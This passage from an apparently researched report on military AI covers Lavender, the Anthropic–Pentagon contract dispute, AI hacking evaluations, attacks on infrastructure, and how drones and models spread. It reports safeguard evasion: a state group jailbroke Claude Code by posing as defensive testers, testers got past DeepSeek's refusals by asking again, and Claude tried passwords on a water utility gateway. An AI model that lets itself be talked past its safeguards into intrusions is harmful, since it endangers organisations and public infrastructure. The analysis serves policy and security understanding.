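If the officers are right, Lavender did enormous harm without becoming broadly capable. Its only task was scoring people, which it did across a whole territory. Commanders made the decisive changes when they chose the threshold, the civilian toll they would accept and how much checking to require.

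### Personal data in commercial models

Israel had its own surveillance data on Gaza. Khlaaf and colleagues worry that commercial general-purpose models could help many more governments watch and target people.

Khlaaf and colleagues start their argument with training data. Companies train these models partly on personal information scraped from websites or bought from data brokers, firms that collect and sell records about people. Data gathered for advertising can also be useful to an intelligence agency. A model retains some of its training data, and an attacker can extract parts of it through ordinary queries, without a copy of the weights. Attempts to remove someone's data from a model may even backfire, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct what the developer removed by comparing the model before and after the change. The researchers conclude that the models link commercial personal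 data to target lists, and that a country's adversaries could exploit this against its citizens.

One example shows how quickly people can build such a system. Someone connected Meta's smart glasses to a commercial face-search service and gave the web addresses the service found to a language model, which inferred strangers' names, jobs and other details.

The example supports only part of the argument. The face-search service made the identification, and the language model worked from the pages the service had found, so removing personal data from the model's training would probably have changed little. An agency that can buy a broker's records would get more complete information from them than from fragments extracted from a model. General-purpose models may matter more because they can cheaply read and link records, a task that once required many analysts.

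Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to address personal data in training sets and to consider keeping military models separate from commercial ones. They also recommend extending limits on the sale of personal data to models trained on it. A 2024 American order restricting data sales to rival countries did not cover those models. Their most promising proposal is to limit the purposes for which personal data can go to third parties for intelligence work. A government may be able to buy records that it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain, and the proposed limit would apply to those records whatever software is used to analyze them. It would not have prevented Lavender, though, if the army collected the data itself.

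### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies a model can also try to limit surveillance through its contract. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but banned using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The most detailed public record of the dispute over those terms is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

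In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the clause or be named a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier's products out of sensitive systems. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

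Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors not to do business with the company. The Pentagon had six months to phase Claude out, so Central Command could still use it in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February.

Pentagon officials argued that the commander-in-chief and the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which was illegal. Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He said the company had wanted officials to call it in real time for any exception to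 its limits, and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, also argued that the military faces operational uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for AI. In a later statement, Anthropic said that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The company also told the court that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model already in use. The Pentagon and cloud providers tested each new version before use. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

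Parnell's assurance does not fully answer Anthropic's concern. If all mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal, Anthropic's ban would not restrict the Pentagon any further. But if current law lets an agency buy location records on millions of Americans from brokers and use Claude to link them, the Pentagon's clause would permit this and Anthropic's might forbid it.

### Two courts, two answers

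Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and the company challenged them in separate courts.

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the law | A 2010 measure on defence procurement | A 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function, whatever the motive |
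| Did officials punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, they acted because it refused a contract term |
| Did the lack of advance notice matter? | Yes | No, because Anthropic later had a chance to respond |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found no sign that officials really feared sabotage. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Government lawyers conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

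The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, said the 2018 act depends on what a company does, not why. Anthropic might have no remote off switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon can't use an old version forever.

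That is true of every company that trains its own models, including those that accept any lawful use. Anthropic differed because it refused, and the judges disagreed about whether an open refusal can count as manipulation. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the act covers deceptive and subversive conduct, not the honest enforcement of a restriction that the government dislikes. She warned that otherwise Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, also criticises the ruling for adding to contractors' uncertainty.

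On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably grant the request. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The designation under the 2018 act remains in force.

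### How much can contract terms prevent?

Anthropic's limits were written terms that the company could not enforce through the software. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores. A breach might therefore become known only if an official or a contractor reported it. An inspector general with access to the scores could check for breaches more reliably.

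The surveillance ban also protected only Americans. Lavender reportedly scored the population of Gaza, and a system that used Claude to do the same in a foreign territory might have complied with the ban. If an officer approved each strike, even after a 20-second review, the ban on autonomous warfare might not have applied either.

Another supplier can also replace one that refuses. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers never raised such concerns. Suppliers now have to consider the financial cost of objecting. Anthropic estimated that the measures Lin blocked would have cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

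The terms still led to a public argument about uses of AI that officials and a contractor might otherwise have settled in private. But winning the case would protect Anthropic only from punishment for refusing. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from a company that sets no such limits.

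## Could military AI attack power, water and other infrastructure?

The offensive cyber operations that Anthropic's terms allowed could target a population's electricity and water supplies. General-purpose models can now break into a well-protected simulated company network without human help. Damaging a power station or waterworks is harder, because an attacker who gets in also needs to know how that plant works and what would break it.

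### From the office network to the machinery

A water company's office network handles email, bills and staff records, while its industrial control system runs the plant. In the control system, small computers called controllers read sensors and operate pumps and valves. Staff watch the readings on screens and can intervene. Companies usually put barriers between the two systems, though some leave controllers exposed to the internet.

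*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, a guide from the security training organisation SANS, divides an attack on a plant into two stages. The attackers first get into a network and gather information. They then develop and test an attack specific to the plant's control system before carrying it out.

The second stage requires knowledge of the plant because the same number in the same place in a controller's memory might open a valve in one plant and slow a fan in another. Attackers also have to know which changes would destroy the machinery, and whether a relief valve, an automatic shutdown or an operator would prevent the damage.

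Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes two sabotage attacks aimed at Israel. At a food producer, an intruder changed valve settings so that liquid refrigerant flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The intruder could send the commands easily but needed to understand refrigeration to choose them. The other attack used ZionSiphon, malware aimed at water treatment and desalination plants. It could spread by USB stick, but a mistake in its target check made it delete itself, and its developers never finished the function meant to raise chlorine levels.

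A rough calculation shows why better break-in skills have a limited effect by themselves. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of entering the office network, then a 20% chance of reaching the control system, a 10% chance of finding a harmful change and a 50% chance of getting past the safety equipment. The chance of damage is

0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.3%

If AI raises the chance of entry to 90%, the total chance of damage rises to 0.9%, and even certain entry would raise it only to 1%. If AI also raises the chance of finding a harmful change from 10% to 60%, the total is 5.4%. The inputs are invented, but they show why plant knowledge matters so much. It also matters whether attempts are easy to repeat, since an attacker with a 0.9% chance at each of 1,000 plants would expect to damage nine.

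### Stuxnet and NotPetya

Two older cyber weapons, neither of which used AI, did great damage with a very narrow range of functions. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, targeted the centrifuges that enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It spread through USB sticks and Windows networks to roughly 100,000 computers, but it did no physical damage on almost all of them because its payload, the part that does the harm, acted only if it found particular Siemens controllers connected to a particular arrangement of equipment. At Natanz it changed the centrifuges' speed while the operators' screens showed normal readings, and it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

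Stuxnet ran on computers all over the world but could damage only one kind of installation. This selectivity required detailed intelligence about Natanz, and the developers reportedly tested the weapon in Israel on centrifuges of the same type. An older sabotage program, fast16, whose core components date from 2005, was similarly selective. According to Help Net Security, it corrupted the results of engineering simulations, in some cases only those relevant to nuclear weapon design.

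NotPetya needed no such knowledge. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. Its one destructive function, making the data on Windows computers unreadable, worked on ordinary office computers anywhere. It posed as ransomware, but paying could not bring the data back. It spread automatically, partly by using a stolen American hacking tool, and reached other countries through the networks of companies with offices in Ukraine. The White House estimated the worldwide damage at $10 billion.

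NotPetya also disrupted infrastructure, although it contained no code designed to attack it. The shipping company Maersk lost the computers that ran its port terminals, and staff at Chernobyl had to measure radiation by hand. In 2021, ransomware hit the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, and the company responded by shutting down a pipeline that supplied almost half the fuel used on the American east coast. An attack on an office network can thus stop a vital service. But Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days, whereas a replacement for a large power transformer can take more than a year to arrive.

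Attacks on industrial controls don't always cause lasting damage either. CRASHOVERRIDE, another weapon of Russian military intelligence, manipulated Kyiv's power system in 2016. CSET's *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* calls the result the first known blackout caused by code and notes that it did no lasting harm.

Neither Stuxnet nor NotPetya needed a wide range of abilities to have great reach, which supports the scale view. But there was a trade-off between tailoring an attack to its target and spreading it widely. Stuxnet could break machinery because its developers had studied one plant, while NotPetya could spread damage across the world because it attacked every victim in the same way. A general-purpose model might weaken that trade-off if it could study each plant it entered and design a suitable attack. It would need broad abilities to do this, because power stations,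 waterworks and refineries break in different ways.

### What the British tests found

The most detailed public tests of AI hacking come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models. It builds simulated networks and has models attack them without human help. One network, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and includes a planted route to full control. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

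In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model completed 22 steps on average. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulation involving an industrial control system, but got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections, so the failure is little evidence of its skill with industrial equipment.

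In a later post, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed both simulations. It solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. This is AISI's most relevant result for infrastructure because the model got past the office computers and completed an attack on simulated controls. AISI's simulations at the time had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

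AISI then built Zero Energy, a harder network with no planted route. It simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research, and doesn't include a power plant despite its name, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Three OpenAI models tried to hack the network.

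| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times are from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its simulations before.

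GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which leaves little doubt that it can usually solve this network. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have only about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve. But repeated runs on one network can't show how often it would succeed on others.

AISI also changed or left out several things that would matter in a real attack:

- It switched off the safeguards that normally limit a model's help with hacking.
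- The network had automatic security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders and responding.
- A setup error gave the models access to more internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the company.
- The network was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users.

Some of these conditions could also have made the task harder, since a smaller network offers fewer ways in and the models had no internet access. AISI regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the result does not measure how the models perform in public use with their safeguards on.

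The result supports OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its highest cyber rating, "Critical", which a model can reach in two ways. One is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal, which Zero Energy tested. The other is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and success on one simulated network isn't evidence that a model can do that.

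Results on real products are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes tests of the model on challenges involving real software and hardware. It solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category.

### AI agents in real intrusions

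In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A few of the intrusions succeeded. The attackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

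Some security researchers were sceptical. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would have let others check its account. The group relied mostly on existing open-source tools, and Anthropic itself said that Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, so it has a commercial reason to stress the threat. And 80% to 90% of the work may account for much less of the difficulty if people chose the targets and made the hardest decisions.

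These objections cast doubt on how independently Claude worked, but they don't show that the campaign didn't happen. The later British tests make Anthropic's general claim more believable, since newer models can do this kind of work in a controlled setting. But the campaign was espionage, and Anthropic reported no attempt to damage machinery.

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to help break into nine Mexican government bodies, including Monterrey's water utility. The attacker was looking for data to steal until Claude identified a gateway to the utility's industrial system as a valuable target, Help Net Security reports. The attacker then told Claude to attack the gateway, and Claude tried common passwords without success. The industrial security company Dragos found no evidence that the attacker saw anything behind the gateway.

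The model helped by recognising a gateway that the attacker didn't know was there, but this takes far less knowledge than working out which change would wreck a pump. Help Net Security therefore somewhat overstates the incident's significance in calling it a sign that models are starting to supply the scarce knowledge attackers lack. The incident is also not evidence of state use, since nobody has identified the attacker.

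The NCSC reports a clear increase since September in attackers using AI agents and attributes it largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses these attackers used were new. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems by accident, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

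Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it "highly likely" (roughly 80% to 90% in British intelligence assessments) that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the country's critical infrastructure by 2028. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the centre also judges China the state best placed to use AI against such targets. States already have a motive to attack infrastructure. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's security service for a failed attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 that could have cut off power to 500,000 people.

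British officials have differed on whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI. In September, Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued that attackers can use AI more freely at present. In its annual review in November, the agency said that defenders would keep the structural advantage because they own the systems and can change them, but only if they invest in using it (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

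In an industrial plant that advantage is harder to use, because installing an update may mean stopping the machinery. INL, an American national laboratory, argues that there is a limit to what skilled digital defence can do, and that AI is bringing that limit closer. A plant can also have protection that doesn't depend on software, such as a mechanical relief valve, which opens at its set pressure even if an intruder controls every computer.

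### Hacking skill came from civilian models

OpenAI and Anthropic built the models in the British tests as general-purpose products rather than developing them from military systems. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI regards the models' hacking skill as increasingly a by-product of improvements in programming and working independently.

This supports the human-choice view, although an army that upgrades its model may also get hacking skill it did not seek. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but four months later GPT-6.2 Astra solved it every time. OpenAI limits the version with fewer restrictions on hacking to approved users, who could include a military.

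Armed forces may have what the civilian model lacks, such as a plant's engineering drawings, intercepted messages from its staff, or the money to build a copy of its equipment. Connecting a model to such material would be integration, as in Maven, and could make an attack on machinery more plausible well before any model could work out unaided how an unfamiliar plant operates.

Russia has damaged Ukraine's grid mainly with missiles and drones, whose effects are easier to predict than those of malware. A cyberattack is more useful when a government wants to deny responsibility or strike far from its own forces. AI would therefore have to make cyberattacks reliable as well as cheap before they could replace bombs in an open war.

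### What would count as evidence

A more convincing test than Zero Energy would use a realistic copy of a working plant that the model had never seen. The model would start outside the office network, with security staff on duty and the safety equipment switched on. It would have to work out how the plant operates and cause a physical effect the testers had defined beforehand. Success at one plant would show that a model could do something like the work behind Stuxnet. Succeeding at several kinds of plant without an engineer's help would be much stronger evidence of a broad destructive capability.

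Testers would also need a comparison group of skilled hackers without the model, because some plants may be easy to damage anyway. According to Thesis9, AISI plans for the next version of Zero Energy to separate attacks that begin outside the network from those that begin with a foothold inside it. This would resolve the uncertainty caused by the setup error, but the test would still lack industrial equipment.

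Investigators should look for records showing whether a person or the AI chose the harmful command. The Monterrey case would have been far more alarming if Claude had got through the gateway, studied the controls and picked a setting that damaged the pumps. An attack in which the model only found a password and an experienced engineer did the rest would be weaker evidence. Ransomware that locked a utility's billing computers could fulfil the NCSC's forecast for 2028 without any AI having operated physical equipment.

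## How AI weapons and models spread

Software that guides a drone or breaks into a computer network can be copied almost for free. But a drone also needs an airframe, a camera and a small computer, which somebody has to sell, smuggle or build. AI weapons therefore spread mainly through trade and capture, while models spread through downloads, leaks and imitation.

### Drones and their parts

Arms sales are the oldest way AI weapons spread. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's Tripoli government had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters in 2020, despite an arms embargo. The panel said the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any of them had selected a target without one. The manufacturer said an operator has to approve each attack.

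In 2025 analysts examined a Shahed attack drone that used a small Nvidia computer to steer itself onto its target. According to UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor*, experts thought Iran might have delivered it to Russia complete, after two years in which it seemed to have sent only components. Private companies also supply such weapons. Ukraine's Azov Corps uses the Hornet, a $5,000 drone from a company owned by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. It has partly automatic targeting and a range of up to 200 km, The Kyiv Independent reports.

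Civilian parts are easier to obtain than finished weapons. In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a Russian drone that searches for and selects targets itself, according to the OECD's *Russian V2U AI-Powered Strike Drone Deployed in Ukraine* (2025). The drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the terrain, and an operator can take over through a mobile phone network. It runs on an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that students and start-ups use. Most of its other parts are Chinese, according to United24 Media.

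On 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a smaller Russian drone, killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026) reports in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that people had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where its software selected the exact target, probably propane tanks. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said it would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The evidence is fairly good because the drones recovered in the city had no antennas and investigators could read the code that listed their targets.

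An Nvidia computer alone is weaker evidence that a weapon uses AI. Ukrainian specialists who found one in a new Russian cruise missile said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile*, 2026). In November, Ukraine's public database held nine records of Nvidia parts from seven types of Russian drone and missile (Jackson, *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles*, 2026). Each record shows that investigators found a part, but not how many weapons carry it.

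Nvidia does not sell the Jetson in Russia, but resellers offer it widely. According to TechSpot, smugglers relabel the computers as consumer gadgets and send them in small parcels through shell companies in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey. American investigators estimated that about $17 million of Nvidia hardware reached Russia through such routes in 2023. If all of it had been Jetsons at $500 each, 34,000 would have arrived. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), a defence ministry adviser said Ukraine shoots down about 30,000 Molniyas a month. Smuggling on the 2023 scale would therefore have supplied enough computers for tests and selected strikes, but not for every Molniya. The trade may have grown since.

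Ukraine has helped make drone guidance cheap. Its developers train small models on small sets of images, so the models run on inexpensive chips and are quick to retrain when the enemy changes its camouflage. The software takes over for the last stretch of the flight, where jamming often cuts the pilot's signal. Bondar estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs an average of 1.3 drones per hit instead of almost seven.

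Each Ukrainian AI drone that lands intact behind Russian lines gives Russia a copy of this software. Ukrainian officials could read the terrain images and target list on the Zaporizhzhia computer because nobody had encrypted it, and Russian engineers can look for the same mistake in Ukrainian drones.

### Do armed groups have self-targeting drones?

Armed groups have used drones for about a decade, but the documented attacks relied on pilots or preset coordinates, neither of which requires software that can recognise objects. In Mosul in 2016 and 2017, Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from commercial quadcopters while watching through the camera. In January 2018, 13 home-made drones attacked Russian bases in Syria, using satellite navigation to reach coordinates entered before launch, according to Russia's defence ministry.

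There appears to be no well-documented case of an armed group using a drone that selected its own target. In the Brookings Institution collection *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan lists such weapons among the capabilities AI may give groups, but cites no attack. In the closest report, DroneXL writes that, according to Anthropic, a freelance Russian team used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of attack drones that would pick targets, including people, with no human veto. Writing such software is much easier than making it work in flight, but judging by this report, people outside an army or arms company can at least attempt it.

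Armed groups may have less use for autonomy, because a pilot can steer a drone into a crowd or a fuel depot that has no jammers. Autonomy would help more if a group wanted to launch fifty drones at once. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since a Jetson costs a few hundred dollars.

### Military use of open-weight models

Armies can download AI models that developers release publicly. In a June 2024 paper, six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a military chatbot based on Meta's open-weight Llama 2 13B. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Chinese army's leading research academy, Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters. Meta called this use unauthorised. Its licence explicitly forbade military applications, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, but Meta could not disable copies on other people's computers.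 The researchers' paper is not evidence that soldiers used ChatBIT.

There is more evidence of military demand for DeepSeek, a Chinese company's family of open-weight models. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle "powered by DeepSeek" that can carry out support tasks autonomously at 50 km/h, according to a Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times (2025). The Jerusalem Post reports that the investigation also found a dozen tenders from Chinese military bodies that year mentioning DeepSeek, and one mentioning its rival Qwen. One procurement document sought a DeepSeek-based command system for a group of unmanned vehicles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*.

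Tenders show what military units wanted to buy, but not whether the products worked. The phrase "powered by DeepSeek" also doesn't specify whether the model steers the P60 or only interprets instructions.

Chinese models also spread to defence work abroad. *SALUTE*, mostly funded by a South Korean arms company, built its defence model from the Chinese model Qwen.

### Theft and leaks

The best-known stolen cyber weapon is EternalBlue. The National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying agency, developed it to exploit a flaw in how Windows computers share files. An attacker could use it to run code on another machine without a password. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. A month later a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online.

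On 12 May, 28 days after the leak, attackers released WannaCry, a ransomware program that used EternalBlue to spread between unpatched computers. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. NotPetya used the same exploit that June. The NSA could not recall its weapon, and when WannaCry struck, many organisations had still not installed a fix released 59 days earlier.

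Model weights can also leak. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced the first Llama and offered it to approved researchers, someone posted its weights on the forum 4chan.

A leaked model could be harder to defend against than a leaked exploit. Installing Microsoft's fix protected a computer from EternalBlue for good, but a model that is good at hacking can look for other flaws and use the fixes themselves to develop attacks. According to *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes in six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. In such cases defenders would have less time than the 59 days between Microsoft's fix and the WannaCry attack.

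### Copying a model through its answers

A company can keep its model's weights secret and still reveal much of what the model has learned, because customers see its answers. In distillation, a developer asks a strong model (the teacher) many questions and trains another model (the student) to give similar answers. The student can learn from worked solutions instead of discovering them by trial and error.

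DistilBERT, a 2019 language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it was trained to imitate, with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute, according to a February 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI. Its developers had the larger model's weights and could copy the probabilities that model gave to different words. Most imitators lack this advantage because outsiders usually see only a model's finished text.

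In early 2026 Google alleged that one actor had prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to extract the way it reasons (also described by Fast Company Middle East). That is far too few answers to train a general-purpose model from scratch, but they could help improve an existing one. For comparison, *SALUTE* used 255,000 questions and answers on defence.

Distillation may help explain how companies with little compute keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Yet the GLM models from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, are only months behind the frontier. Published research and skilled staff could also explain some of this.

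### Why an old capability gets cheaper

Even without copying anything, a developer can match last year's capabilities for less than the first developer spent. Chips improve, so each dollar buys more computation, and better algorithms and training data reduce the computation needed.

If the cost falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall from C₀ to C₁ is

t = log(C₀ / C₁) / log r

If reaching a given level of capability costs $100 million today, the cost must fall a thousandfold to reach $100,000. That takes about 6.3 years (log 1,000 / log 3) if the cost falls threefold each year, or three years if it falls tenfold.

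The rate at which the compute needed for a given AI capability falls is very uncertain. An influential 2024 study found that the requirement fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, an institute that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, estimated a 16- to 60-fold fall per year for models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

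These estimates cover only software. Computing power per dollar has also grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The last column of the table combines the two by multiplying each software rate by 1.49.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years from $100 million to $100,000, software only | Years with cheaper chips as well |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 10.0 | 6.3 |
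| 3-fold (2024 study) | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 1.8 | 1.6 |

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have few data points, and published estimates of progress range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Tuning models to do well on standard tests can also make progress look faster than it is.

The cost could start falling more slowly well before it reaches $100,000, because some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In one experiment that Epoch AI cites, a modern transformer, the design behind most language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run with 30 times the compute. A group with $100,000 to spend would get less of that benefit. The calculation also leaves out the cost of staff, data and failed experiments.

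Most armies and armed groups can download a model that somebody else has trained, so the price of running a model will matter more to them than the price of training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of achieving a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls five- to tenfold a year.

AISI found an even larger cost difference in hacking when it compared Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months later. On tasks that both solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. V4-Pro did worse on longer attacks, so the saving applies only to work that both models can do.

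### How far behind are open-weight models?

The time open-weight models take to match frontier models is a rough measure of the adaptation buffer. Recent estimates of this lag range from about four to ten months.

| Measurement | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Combined index of hacking ability | 6–7 months |
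| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index of general ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Nine tests with public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Eight tests with private questions | 8–10 months |

*How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests in all, and the open models came closer to the frontier when the questions were public, as the last two rows show. Their developers may have trained them on those questions or on similar ones. If so, the longer lag on the other tests is a better guide to how the models would do on an unfamiliar job, and Epoch AI's general figure of four months might be too short.

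AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones in hacking by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap seems to have shrunk. But the closed models that AISI found they had caught up with were from November 2025 and February 2026, before two unusually large jumps in April 2026, from Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI, an American government testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

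GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's hardest simulated network on every attempt, came out in November 2026. If downloadable models stay four to ten months behind, the first one with similar skill will be available to anyone between March and September 2027. It could take longer if Astra was another large jump.

A company that runs its own model can watch for misuse and ban customers, but it permanently loses those powers once it releases the weights. Users would then face few restrictions. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

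### What is hard to copy

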